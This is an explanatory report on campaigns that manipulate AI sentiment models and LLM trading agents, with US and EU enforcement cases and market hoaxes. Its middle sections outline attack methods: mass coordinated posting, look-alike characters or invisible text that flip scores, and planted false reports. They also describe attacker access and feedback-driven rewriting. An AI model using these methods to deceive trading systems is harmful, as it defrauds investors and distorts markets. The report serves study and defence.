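# Coordinated posting campaigns against AI models that read market sentiment

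## How posts become trading signals, and how they can be attacked

A sentiment model reads text about a security, such as a share or a cryptocurrency, and rates how positive or negative the text is. Trading systems apply these models to social media posts and news, combine the results into a sentiment score for each security (in this report, a number from -1 to +1), and buy or sell partly on that score. Some use a large language model (LLM), a general text model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, for the scoring, and some let the LLM choose the trade as well.

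Much of the text comes from platforms where anyone can open an account, so anyone can try to steer the systems that read it. One person might try with a single post, while a coordinated campaign uses several accounts under common direction and makes their posts look independent. Some of the accounts may be bots, which are run wholly or mostly by software. Campaigns usually make money through one of two old frauds. In a pump-and-dump, the promoter buys a security, promotes it with misleading claims and sells as the price rises. In a short-and-distort, the promoter bets that the price will fall and then spreads misleading bad news to push it down. Both frauds originally targeted human readers, but they can also target software that trades on posts.

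### From a post to an order

A shareholder in Halden Robotics, an invented company with the ticker HLDN, posts: "$HLDN delivered fewer robots than last quarter. Not a good sign for anyone still holding." The dollar sign turns the ticker into a cashtag, a label for posts about a security. A program that collects posts searches the platform for that cashtag and picks up this post and 59 others that day.

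A filter then removes exact duplicates, advertising and posts in languages the model handles badly, which leaves, say, 48. Next, the system matches each post to a company. A cashtag can mislead, because some posts list ten tickers to attract attention, and a crypto token may have the same ticker as a company. News headlines often give only a company name. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes a trading system in which a language model assigns each headline to the best-fitting company in the portfolio, and a second step scores it from -1 to +1. Suppose matching leaves 40 posts about Halden, and the shareholder's post scores -0.6.

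The system then combines the 40 scores into one. The simplest method is a plain average, which here is +0.10. Some real systems give more weight to recent posts or to accounts with many followers, and some smooth the score over several days. Next, the system combines the sentiment score with price data. Rizvani and colleagues use a forecast from an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, that takes only daily prices as input. Suppose Halden's trader buys when the sentiment score exceeds +0.30 and the price forecast points up, and sells when the score drops below -0.30 and the forecast points down. At +0.10, the system sends no order.

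### Four kinds of reader

The oldest kind of sentiment model is a word list, which scores a text by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. It needs little computing power and is easy to audit, since anyone can see which words produced the score, but it handles context poorly. In the Halden post, a simple list counts "good" but misses the "not" before it, and may well return a positive score.

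Finance classifiers learn from labelled examples instead. FinBERT, the best known, is a fairly small language model that developers tuned on financial text. It outputs probabilities for positive, neutral and negative, and users commonly subtract the negative probability from the positive one to get a single score. If FinBERT gave the Halden post 0.10 for positive and 0.70 for negative, the score would be -0.6. Developers have since tuned larger models for finance, such as FinGPT and FinLLaMA. Rizvani and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark on which one model tuned for finance reached 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for GPT-4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, so this result is weak evidence about how current general models would compare.

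A third group of models predicts price direction without scoring sentiment first. These networks train on past tweets and prices, with no labels marking posts as positive or negative, and output up or down for the next day or so. If angry posts tended to precede rises in the training data, the network may predict a rise when posts are angry, so an auditor can't check its output by judging whether the posts sound cheerful.

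The newest kind is the trading agent, an LLM-based program that reads market data and text and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) built one in 130 lines of Python around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each trading day, the program gives the model prices, volume, technical indicators and text from sources such as news and social media. The model returns an action, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. In their judgement, this is the realistic retail set-up, because slower agents that make many model calls act after the news has lost its value. Retail customers can choose newer models, however, and Wang and Saxena also tested some, including GPT-5.

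An agent like this does the scoring, aggregation and combination in a single step, so an auditor loses the intermediate number that a conventional system would log. Some agents also keep a memory, which means a false headline can affect trades after it has been removed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example. An altered headline about an analyst upgrade enters an agent's feed on day 1, and the agent records in its memory that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. Removing the headline from the feed on day 2 would not have prevented either purchase, because the agent had already stored its conclusion.

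### Who runs them

Professional use is hard to measure because funds seldom disclose what goes into their models, and a vendor's client list would not show who trades on the sentiment scores. Rizvani and colleagues name Refinitiv and Bloomberg among the vendors whose news streams trading systems take in. They also surveyed 27 practitioners in financial technology, whose answers supported the design of their test system. This evidence makes the pipeline plausible but does not show how common it is.

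Retail use is better documented, because several American brokers opened customer accounts to AI agents in 2026 and publicized it. On 31 March, Public (2026) launched agents that carry out rules customers describe in plain language. Robinhood followed on 27 May, letting customers connect an outside agent to a separate account. The agent could reach only the money deposited there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). By 29 September, more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, according to Robinhood (2026). The second figure includes uses such as looking up data, so it doesn't show how many trades the agents made.

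Interactive Brokers expanded AI trading in stages. On 1 June, Interactive Brokers (2026) announced a link to Claude that required the client to approve every trade. In July, it opened the connection to nearly any AI tool that supports the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside services. On 21 October, it announced autonomous trading for eligible clients, with no approval of individual orders. Charles Schwab has been more careful. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* describes an October pilot with a single AI model that cannot move client funds.

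These agents' exposure to social media depends on what each customer connects to them. Public says its agents run when conditions set by the customer are met and do not recommend trades. If the condition is a price threshold, posts play no part in the decision. Public may also accept outside agents; Finder, a comparison site, says it connects to Claude and others. But one of the paid add-ons that Robinhood announced in September, at $8 a month, tracks emerging narratives in social chatter across thousands of US stocks. An agent with that subscription takes in the same kind of material as the Halden pipeline.

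The brokers limit the damage an agent can do. Robinhood asks the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns the setting off. Interactive Brokers confines autonomous trading to a separate pot of cash, requires at least ten approved trades over two weeks first, and rules out margin, short selling and penny stocks, according to its *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*. The penny-stock ban is useful here because it keeps agents away from the cheap, thinly traded shares that are easiest to promote. These rules restrict trading, but they leave the customer to judge whether the text an agent reads is true. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the company does not supervise, monitor or audit third-party agents. Ren and colleagues note that US bank supervisors' model-risk guidance of April 2026 also leaves generative and agentic AI outside its scope.

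### Three ways to steer a reader

The most obvious method is to publish many posts that lean the same way. Each post can be an unremarkable opinion that the model scores correctly, because the attack works by shifting the average when the scores are aggregated. The posts must get through the filter first, so they have to differ enough to pass as the work of separate people.

An altered-wording attack makes a small change to text that alters a model's output without changing what the text means to people. Rizvani and colleagues test two such changes. Look-alike characters in a company's name can prevent the matching step from linking the headline to the company, and text that people cannot see can reverse the sentiment score. The change might also be an ordinary synonym that the model misreads.

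A false-report attack plants an invented but ordinary-looking claim where a model will read it as news, as the 2013 hoax from the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account did. Matching and scoring both work properly on such a post. For example, a model that scores an invented report of a fraud investigation as bad news has interpreted the language correctly, but it errs by treating the claim as evidence.

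People often confuse the last method, the false report, with prompt injection, which is text meant to give a model new instructions. According to Wang and Saxena, prompt injection attacks the agent's instructions, while a false report supplies the kind of input those instructions tell the agent to act on. A trading agent could therefore resist prompt injection completely and still act on a false report.

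The three methods behave very differently in the Halden example. When the attacker rewords the shareholder's post, its score flips from -0.6 to +0.6.

| What the attacker does | Posts scored | Sentiment score | Order, if the price forecast points up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | +0.10 | None |
| Adds 20 posts that score +0.8 each | 60 | +0.33 | Buy |
| Rewords the shareholder's post | 40 | +0.13 | None |
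| Adds one false report that scores -0.9 | 41 | +0.08 | None |

When a system averages 40 posts, only posting in large numbers has much effect on the score. The rewording fooled the model completely but barely moved the average. Rewording becomes dangerous when a system relies on very few texts, such as one headline a day for a small company. The false report also has little effect on the average, but a trading agent may not average posts at all. It may read 40 opinions and one report of an investigation, and sell because of the report. Attackers can also combine the methods, for instance by having several accounts repeat the same invented claim so that it appears to have several sources.

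### What an attacker knows and controls

Wang and Saxena assume the weakest attacker, someone who can only post from a public account. This person does not know the agent's prompt, model or internal parameters, and cannot access its code or compromise a major news outlet. Security researchers call this black-box access. Rizvani and colleagues assume a somewhat stronger attacker, who still knows nothing about the model's internals but knows at least one stock in the portfolio and can alter a published headline on a single day, either by writing the piece or by breaking into the route between publisher and reader. When a system scrapes social media, anyone can write what it reads.

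Some attackers can see how the target responds. Wang and Saxena describe an earlier system, AutoRedTrader, that rewrites its misinformation using feedback from the agent it is attacking. Outsiders rarely get such feedback from a private fund, but they can practise on a similar agent of their own.

Attackers are in the strongest position when they have white-box access, meaning they have the model's parameters and can calculate which word changes will move its output most. They are unlikely to have this access to a proprietary model. But FinBERT is free to download, so if an operator uses it unchanged, attackers can test their posts on an exact copy. They still don't know the filter, the weights in the average or the trading rule, and a test that attacks only the classifier doesn't cover these.

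### From a changed score to a profit

A campaign can move a score without causing a trade. Suppose Halden's trader smooths the score by averaging today's with yesterday's. The 20 extra posts lift today's score to +0.33, but yesterday's was +0.10, so the smoothed score of about +0.22 falls short of the threshold. A forecast of a falling price would also have blocked the purchase. Similarly, in the AutoRedTrader tests of trading agents, 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade, according to a summary by Ren and colleagues.

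To profit from a changed trade, the attacker needs a position in the security before the trade happens, a large enough price move, and a way to close the position that costs less than the move brings in. Wang and Saxena count any change in the agent's decision as a success because, they argue, the attacker could sell the stock short beforehand and buy it back after the agent sells. But their attacker has no capital or brokerage account, and one retail agent's order would hardly move a large company's share price. Their argument requires many agents to react to the same post together. Studies that report losses usually rely on a backtest, which replays a trading strategy on historical prices. A backtest can estimate what the victim would have lost but not what anyone else would have gained, because historical prices do not respond to the victim's orders.

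### Attack success rate and false positive rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that change the model's output or trade. Wang and Saxena first record the agent's decision on clean text, with the model's temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. They then add the attack text, run the agent ten times at a temperature of 0.1, and count the runs in which the action or the number of shares differs from the first decision.

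Suppose an agent decides to hold Halden after reading clean text, and a tester then shows it a false report in 50 runs. It sells in 14 runs, buys in 6 and holds in the other 30. The decision changed in 20 of the 50 runs, so the attack success rate is 40%. An attacker who had bet on a fall would care only about the 14 sales, or 28%. The tester should also rerun the clean text 50 times at the same temperature. If the decision changes in 3 of those runs, 6% of decisions change without an attack, and some of the 40% is noise. Under Wang and Saxena's rule, reducing a purchase from 100 shares to 90 also counts as a success, so a high success rate can include many small changes.

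The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that a detector or defence wrongly flags or blocks. If a filter sees 1,000 genuine posts and blocks 30, its false positive rate is 3%. If the same feed also contains 10 fake posts and the filter catches 8, it blocks 38 posts in total, and 30 of them, nearly four in five, are genuine. Wang and Saxena want the attack success rate for defences to be reported at a fixed false positive rate, because a filter that blocks every post would cut the attack success rate to zero but leave the trader with no posts to read.

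## What enforcement cases show about real campaigns

In the best-documented US cases over stock promotion on social media, the authorities name followers, shareholders and members of chat groups as the victims. Software may also have traded on the same posts, but prosecutors had little reason to find out, because deceiving followers is enough for a fraud charge. Trading records show who bought and when, but not whether a program had read a tweet first. The cases are therefore good evidence of how people organize campaigns, but they reveal little about how models respond to them.

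### Atlas Trading

Perry Matlock and Edward Constantinescu founded Atlas Trading in 2018 as a free stock-trading forum on Discord, a chat platform, and it grew to more than 250,000 members. In December 2022, a federal grand jury in Texas indicted the two founders and six other men who promoted stocks online. According to the indictment (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States of America v. Edward Constantinescu*, 2022), the eight made at least $114 million between January 2020 and April 2022 by recommending shares they were secretly selling. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued the same men that month and put the profit at about $100 million in its complaint (SEC, 2022). One of the eight, Daniel Knight, has pleaded guilty. The other seven deny the charges and no court has tried the facts, so the details are still allegations.

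The eight men posted under well-known online names, not through bots or fake accounts, and together had over 1.5 million Twitter followers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Men Indicted for $114 Million Securities Fraud Scheme Orchestrated Through Social*. Their followers knew the men were friends, but not that they privately agreed on what to buy and when to post, or that they were selling as they posted.

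A trade in China SXT Pharmaceuticals, a stock that cost about 25 cents, shows how quickly a campaign could move. On Friday 11 September 2020, Gary Deel told John Rybarczyk that he had bought the stock and would post about it on Monday, and Rybarczyk bought 400,000 shares. On Monday, Deel sent him a draft tweet, and Rybarczyk suggested adding a share count and price targets to make it more tempting. Matlock bought 146,097 shares around the market open.

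Deel claimed in a tweet at 9:32 that he had added 100,000 shares. By 9:38 he had sold all 62,103 shares he owned, yet at 9:50 he tweeted that the stock should run for days. Matlock told the forum at 9:33 that he had bought some "with you", but he was already selling. Rybarczyk shared Deel's 9:32 tweet with his own followers just before 9:35, began selling almost immediately and had sold all his shares by 10:29. The three sold at about 28 cents a share and made $19,324 in total.

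The scheme suited people who watched their phones and bought within minutes. A sentiment system that trades once a day would have reacted after all three had sold. One that collects posts by cashtag might have missed the start, because the first tweets by Deel and Rybarczyk, as quoted in the indictment, give the ticker without a dollar sign. The first quoted tweet with a cashtag is the one from 9:50.

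Other campaigns lasted long enough for slower systems to react. Between August and October 2021, the defendants posted about Camber Energy, an oil and gas company, roughly 1,000 times, or about 11 times a day. The share price rose from $0.46 to $4.37 and then fell back to $1.30. The posts may not explain the whole increase, because oil and gas prices were also rising, as the defendants noted in some of their tweets. Most of the alleged profit came from a single sale on 5 October. Constantinescu tweeted a price target of more than $10 and, within about 40 minutes, sold 2.07 million shares at $2.61 for a gain of $4.3 million.

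| Stock | Period | Share price | Alleged profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China SXT | September 2020 | Bought at about $0.25, sold at about $0.28 | $19,324 |
| ABVC BioPharma | August 2021 | Bought at $3.49, sold at $3.69, opened next day at $2.71 | $59,345 |
| Camber Energy | August to October 2021 | Rose from $0.46 to $4.37, fell to $1.30 | $5,462,313 |
| DatChat | August to October 2021 | Rose from about $4 to $15.09, fell to $3.74 by December | At least $6 million, from Constantinescu's sales on 13 and 14 October |

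In the indictment, prosecutors itemize profits for only ten stocks, which add up to about $14 million of the $114 million total. Some posts earned almost nothing. On 10 September 2021, Matlock bought 130,000 Camber shares, told the forum that the stock was looking good, and sold them all within about two minutes for a gain of $165.

Private messages are the main evidence of coordination. In July 2020, a man who helped run the forum warned Matlock that the pattern was becoming too obvious, because one of them would post a stock and another would announce two minutes later that he had joined. The following January, Constantinescu told Matlock to hold back his posts so the group would look less obvious. According to the SEC, anyone could read the forum's Discord channel for small companies, but only people approved by the founders and a few others could post there.

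Ordinary followers helped spread the defendants' posts. In a recorded conversation, Tom Cooperman, another defendant, described how Rybarczyk's fans would retweet his alerts a few minutes later and say that they had bought too. In the Halden example, 20 extra positive posts in a day were enough to trigger a purchase. Eight men posting 11 times a day might not reach that number on their own, but they easily could with their fans' help. Most of the accounts involved would belong to sincere people, so a detector that looks for bots would find little suspicious about them.

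The defendants' words suggest that they were targeting people. Constantinescu said on a podcast that when he named a stock, "everybody and their mom" would buy it. Knight, in another recording, spoke of taking money from "idiots". The charges concern followers and other investors, and prosecutors don't allege that anyone wrote a post with software in mind.

### The defence, the dismissal and the appeal

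The seven remaining defendants first won on the question of what counts as fraud. In May 2023, a few months after the indictment, the Supreme Court held in *Ciminelli v. United States* that a fraud scheme must aim at money or some other traditional form of property, and that depriving someone of valuable economic information is not enough. Rybarczyk's lawyers based a motion on that decision and on *United States v. Greenlaw*, in which the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, had required an intent to deceive and cheat. According to Dynamis LLP's *Dynamis Secures Dismissal in “Atlas Trading” Stock Fraud Case*, the word "and" was critical because it meant that a lie alone was not enough.

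Judge Andrew Hanen agreed and dismissed the case on 20 March 2024, shortly before trial. In his view, the defendants had withheld only the truth about their own trading plans. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers’ Pump-and-Dump Appeal* (2025), he reasoned that the followers got what they bargained for because they bought shares on the market at market prices and received them.

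While the government's appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Kousisis v. United States*. A contractor had won state work by falsely promising to use a disadvantaged business as a subcontractor, and the Court held that such a lie can be fraud even if the customer loses nothing. On 2 October 2025, the Fifth Circuit applied that decision to Atlas Trading and reinstated the charges. Engelhardt (2025), in *United States of America versus Edward Constantinescu*, wrote for the court that the alleged lies had induced followers to part with their money, and that it made no difference whether the shares were worth the price. It also made no difference that the defendants wanted to make a profit and did not want to hurt anyone. He added that the money the victim loses need not be the same money the defendant gains, which matters on a stock exchange because buyers seldom know whose shares they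 are buying.

Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel object, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Quinn Emanuel Discusses Fifth Circuit Decision Reinstating Securities Fraud Indictment*, that the Fifth Circuit gave little guidance on how to identify the object of a scheme. The bid-rigging contractor in *Ciminelli* also wanted money, but the Supreme Court treated his scheme as one about information.

The appeals court sent the case back to Texas for further proceedings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al*. Hanen then withdrew and Judge Alfred Bennett took over. As of April 2026, the court had set no trial date, according to *Case Status*, a page on which Matlock argues his innocence.

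Matlock also sets out the defence a jury may hear. He argues that the indictment identifies no false statement about any company's business or finances, only remarks about the speakers' own positions and hopes that he thinks give investors no information about what a share is worth. The argument has some force for price targets, which everyone knows are guesses. It is much weaker for false claims about holdings. Prosecutors say Cooperman tweeted in July 2021 that he was still holding 50,000 shares of Universe Pharmaceuticals after he had sold all of them. That is a statement of fact, and followers deciding whether to sell would want to know if it was true.

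The SEC has since brought similar charges against another popular member of the forum, named Sabo.

### Short sellers and their imitators

A campaign can push a price down by impersonating trusted sources, even without a large following. In January 2013, James Craig, a trader in Scotland, opened Twitter accounts that imitated Muddy Waters and Citron Research, two firms known for critical reports on companies. He tweeted false news of official investigations involving Audience, an audio chip maker, and Sarepta Therapeutics, a drug company. Audience's shares fell 28% before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading, and Sarepta's fell 16%. In November 2015, the SEC charged Craig under its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, and a federal grand jury in California indicted him. Craig ran both accounts himself, so the case did not involve a coordinated group, and his own trades were largely unsuccessful.

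Craig's case is the closest of those described here to the false-report attack. The prices fell quickly enough that trading programs could well have taken part, but speed alone doesn't prove it, since people who follow a stock closely also sell within minutes of such news. The SEC described the harm as a fall in the share price and did not say who had sold.

The SEC alleged that Andrew Left, the real publisher of Citron Research, recommended trades in 23 stocks and then immediately reversed his own positions, making about $20 million, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Charges Short Publisher for Manipulation Scheme Targeting Retail Investors*. On 1 June 2026, a jury in California convicted him in the parallel criminal case. It was the first criminal trial conviction for this kind of social media fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Conviction Is a Social Media Securities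 Fraud Signal* (2026), whose lead author helped prosecute the Atlas Trading case. Left's lawyers argued that he had no duty to disclose his trades and had given honest opinions. Prosecutors answered that anyone who chooses to speak to the market must not mislead it by leaving out facts.

A civil jury reached a similar result in *SEC v. Gallagher*, finding a trader liable for promoting penny stocks on Twitter while selling into the demand he created. Law360's *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial* appears to cover the same case, in which a New York judge refused a new trial over a $2.5 million scheme. Scalping here means recommending a security while secretly planning to trade the other way. Left and Gallagher each spoke to investors, and neither case depended on how a program had read their words.

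### Crypto, chat groups and AI-written rumours

Crypto promoters have used the same method on tokens. In March 2021, federal prosecutors in New York charged the software entrepreneur John McAfee and his adviser Jimmy Gale Watson over promotions in late 2017 and early 2018. Their team bought little-known tokens, and McAfee recommended them to his Twitter followers without disclosing the holdings. The team then sold as prices rose and made a profit of about $2 million. McAfee died in a Spanish prison in June 2021. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets and polices commodity fraud, treated the tokens as commodities, and in 2022 a court ordered Watson to pay more than $290,000. Here, too, the authorities described the victims as investors who trusted a celebrity. Other pump groups recruit members openly and announce a token at a set time, and researchers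 have studied ways to detect them.

In a ramp-and-dump, promoters work through private chats, so outsiders see very little of the campaign. People posing as investment advisers approach victims through advertisements and messages, move them into chat groups, and tell them when to buy a small stock and at what price. In early 2025, prosecutors in Chicago seized about $214 million and charged seven people in a case over China Liberal Education, a small company listed on Nasdaq. Its shares had lost nearly all their value in one day that January.

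More recently, on 30 June 2026, federal prosecutors in New York filed civil forfeiture complaints to keep more than $19.5 million in cash and stock, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million* (2026). They had seized the assets in connection with two Hong Kong companies listed on Nasdaq, CTRL Group and Dreamland. Civil forfeiture is a claim against the assets and does not convict anyone. The US attorney, Jay Clayton, warned investors about thinly traded foreign companies.

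The organizers of a private chat group deceive its members one at a time, so almost none of the deception appears in the public posts that a sentiment model reads. A trading agent can still lose money if it treats the rising price and volume as a reason to buy. An operator who monitors only the text feed would find nothing suspicious.

The best-known Chinese example of an AI-written rumour concerns iFlytek, a maker of speech-recognition software. On 24 May 2023, its shares fell by more than 9% during the day after an article about supposed serious risks at the company spread online. iFlytek said that someone had produced the article with generative AI, but this does not show who sold the shares. The example is also weaker evidence than a court case because it rests on the company's own account of the fall.

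### Is deceiving an algorithm market manipulation?

Suppose a false report about Halden Robotics leads a trading agent to sell its owner's shares, and no human reads the report. Whether this is illegal depends on whether the law requires someone to be deceived and, if so, who.

US securities fraud law refers to defrauding a "person". Rule 10b-5 bans three things in connection with buying or selling a security: schemes to defraud, untrue or misleading statements of material fact, and any practice that operates as "a fraud or deceit upon any person". The criminal statute in the Atlas Trading case, section 1348 of title 18 of the US Code, carries up to 25 years in prison. It covers schemes to "defraud any person" and, separately, schemes to obtain money or property by false pretences in connection with the purchase or sale of a security.

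When a trading agent relies on a lie and gives up its owner's shares, the obvious view is that the owner has been deceived, though a defendant could argue that nobody was, because software holds no beliefs. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning supports the first view, since the court considered whether the lie induced someone to hand over money or property and didn't require a net loss. But the followers in that case had read the posts themselves, so the court didn't have to decide whether a program can be deceived on its owner's behalf.

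Courts have come closer to the question in spoofing cases. A spoofer places orders planning to cancel them before they trade, which gives others a false picture of supply and demand. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, used a program that placed and cancelled large orders within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to follow, so most of the traders it misled were other programs. A Chicago jury convicted him in 2015 under section 1348 and a separate ban on spoofing, and the regional appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, upheld the verdict in 2017. The same court has since relied on *Kousisis* to uphold the convictions of three more spoofers. Will Johnston, a former prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the Atlas Trading allegations are in some ways closer to spoofing than to a traditional pump-and-dump. If he is right, the spoofing decisions would help prosecutors in a case about posts aimed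 at machines.

Prosecutors must also show that a lie was material, for which American courts use two tests. Under the traditional test in securities law, a lie is material if a reasonable investor would probably find the information important, given everything else that is available. Under the test from the mail and wire fraud statutes, it is material if it could influence the decision-maker it was addressed to. According to Bloomberg Government, courts have not settled which test governs section 1348, although the Fifth Circuit has applied the second at least once.

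The choice of test could decide a case about text aimed at machines. Text that people cannot see is hard to call important to a reasonable investor. Under the other test, it may be enough that the text could sway the program it was meant for. The ban on untrue statements also fits altered-wording attacks badly, because the visible sentence may be true. Prosecutors would probably have to rely on the ban on schemes to defraud and treat the hidden change as the deceptive act.

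Another obstacle to enforcement shrank in June 2026, when the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the SEC's broad power to recover illegal profits, as Newsday (2026) reported. The Court ruled against Ongkaruck Sripetch, who had taken part in schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies and argued that the SEC must first prove that individual investors lost money. That proof could be very hard to assemble after a campaign against trading software, because the losses might be spread across thousands of accounts whose owners never saw the post. The SEC can still recover no more than the profit from the fraud, and the money ordinarily goes back to investors where feasible, according to the Associated Press (2026).

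European law covers such attacks more easily. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation largely by the signals that conduct sends to the market. Spreading information, including rumours, is manipulation if it gives or is likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and if the person knew or should have known that the information was false or misleading. The wording does not require a human reader. The article also covers any "form of deception or contrivance" that is likely to affect a price, which could include hidden text attached to a true headline. Its examples include voicing an opinion while concealing a position that stands to gain from it, which closely matches the conduct alleged at Atlas Trading. Article 15 bans both manipulation and attempts at it, so an attacker can break the law even if the post fails to move the model.

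In the best-known acquittal for outwitting a trading program, Norway's Supreme Court cleared two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, of market manipulation in May 2012. They had worked out how a program at Timber Hill, a subsidiary of Interactive Brokers, priced thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. The program raised its price by about the same amount after any purchase, large or small, so the two men made small purchases to lift the price and then sold larger holdings to the program. A court in Oslo had convicted them in 2010.

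The acquittal would not help someone who plants false reports. Larsen and Veiby made real purchases with their own money and told no lies, and Timber Hill had chosen the pricing rule they exploited. Someone who invents a fraud investigation supplies false information, whether a person or a program reads it. The Norwegian judgment also predates the Market Abuse Regulation. It is more useful to someone who places genuine trades and correctly predicts how a badly designed system will respond, though a court would still consider whether the trades gave a misleading signal.

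### What firms must monitor and report

A firm that trades on sentiment has legal duties concerning its orders, but hardly any specific to the posts it reads. EU rules require investment firms that trade by algorithm to use an automated surveillance system to monitor their own activity for signs of manipulation. Under Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, anyone who professionally arranges or executes transactions must report suspicious orders and transactions, including suspected attempts at market abuse, to the national regulator without delay.

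In the United States, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires its members to supervise their business and have procedures for reviewing trades for manipulation. Brokers must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, normally within 30 days of detecting them. A retail customer who runs an agent at home has none of these duties. Robinhood says it does not monitor third-party agents, but it must still watch for suspicious trades in its customers' accounts. In June 2026, soon after Robinhood and Interactive Brokers opened accounts to AI agents, US lawmakers pressed the SEC over AI trading.

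These duties work best at the manipulator's own broker. In the China SXT trade, a broker could see that Deel had bought 62,103 shares and sold them all within six minutes of a tweet recommending the stock. The broker of a deceived trading agent would see only an ordinary purchase by a customer with no link to the promoters, which would give a surveillance system looking for manipulators nothing to flag. The reporting forms also focus on transactions, so a firm that notices 30 accounts repeating an invented claim but can't connect them to any trade may have no suspicious transaction to report, though it can still send the regulator a tip.

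Such a tip is much more useful with the original posts attached. According to the SEC, the Atlas Trading defendants deleted old tweets and Discord chats, and a system that stores only sentiment scores could not recover them. An operator should therefore keep each post as it arrived, including any invisible characters, along with the account name, the time, the score and any order that followed. With those records, an investigator can check whether the accounts that posted a claim belong to someone who traded on it, and the operator can show why its system bought or sold.

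## Whether false posts move prices, and who reacts to them

A single false report can move the share price of even the largest companies, though usually only for minutes. In the three best-known cases, prices jumped at about the time of the report and mostly reversed once someone denied it. Such a reversal is good evidence that someone traded on the false claim. It is much harder to establish whether people or programs did the trading, because the published accounts describe the headlines and prices but not the orders that moved the prices.

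### The Associated Press tweet, 2013

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that there had been two explosions in the White House and that President Obama was injured. Wang and Saxena identify the hackers as the Syrian Electronic Army. The main US share indexes fell about 1% within minutes, according to KQED. Twitter users shared the post 4,000 times in under five minutes, according to Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading*. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen.

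Reuters estimated that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136.5 billion in value. WatersTechnology's *2013 Review* puts the loss at $121 billion and adds that oil prices and bond yields dropped too. These figures measure the fall in market value, not the amount sold. A few trades at a lower price reduce the paper value of every share, including those whose owners didn't trade. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* is therefore misleading when it describes investors unloading $134 billion of shares.

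### The fake Vinci press release, 2016

At 16:05 Paris time on 22 November 2016, several news agencies received an email that looked like a press release from Vinci, a large French construction group. It said that Vinci had wrongly kept more than €3.5 billion of operating costs out of its profit figures and had dismissed its finance director. Two journalists on the Bloomberg Paris desk that turned press releases into instant headlines published the first headline at 16:06:04.

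The French markets regulator, the AMF, reconstructed what followed in its *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019). It concluded that the journalists could not have read all 590 words of the release in a minute, let alone checked them. Vinci's shares fell 18.28% in eight minutes. At 16:08, a colleague who used to cover Vinci warned the two journalists that someone had sent Bloomberg a fake Vinci release in 2014, and he soon noticed that the web address in the new one was wrong. A spokesman denied the story at 16:10, but Bloomberg did not start withdrawing its headlines until 16:14.

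The Euronext exchange suspended trading at 16:15 and reopened it at 16:19 at a price close to the earlier level, according to VINCI. The shares still closed down more than 4%. The AMF later asked Euronext to review its threshold for automatic halts, which was then a 10% move, so that trading would stop sooner.

Bloomberg already had software that flagged emails from unknown senders, but it then recognized the addresses of only 8 of the 40 companies in France's main share index, and Vinci was not among them. Because the software also flagged genuine releases from the other 32, its warning was almost useless to journalists, who could dismiss it with one click.

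The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million for publishing information it should have known was false. A Paris appeal court cut the fine to €3 million in 2021, and Bloomberg appealed again. Reuters reported that when the original fine became public, Bloomberg complained that the regulator had not found the hoaxer. Without knowing who that was, nobody can say whether the hoax was a short-and-distort scheme or whether the hoaxer traded at all.

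### The tariff headline, 2025

On the morning of 7 April 2025, US shares were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. A Fox News interviewer had asked Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. A false headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China then spread on X. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traces the headline to one person's misreading of Hassett's answer, while AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) calls its origin unclear. The headline may well have been an honest mistake.

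Accounts by PolitiFact, Michigan Public (2025) and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* give most of the timeline.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 | The S&P 500 begins a ten-minute rise worth $2.4 trillion |
| About 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with nearly 700 followers, posts the headline |
| 10:12 | Cheers break out on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
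| About 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous X account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats the headline |
| 10:14 | CNBC presenters mention it on air, and the website ForexLive warns that its source is unclear |
| 10:18 | The rise ends |
| 10:41 | The S&P 500 has lost $2.5 trillion after a White House denial |

The rise began about three minutes before the first known post. An earlier post may have gone unnoticed, or some traders may have misheard the interview themselves. Part of the gain may also have been an ordinary rebound, since measuring from the morning's low gives the largest possible gain. CNBC's presenters brought up the headline to explain a rally that was already under way, so the rally helped to spread the headline as well as being partly caused by it. The sharp fall after the denial is therefore better evidence of the headline's effect than the rise.

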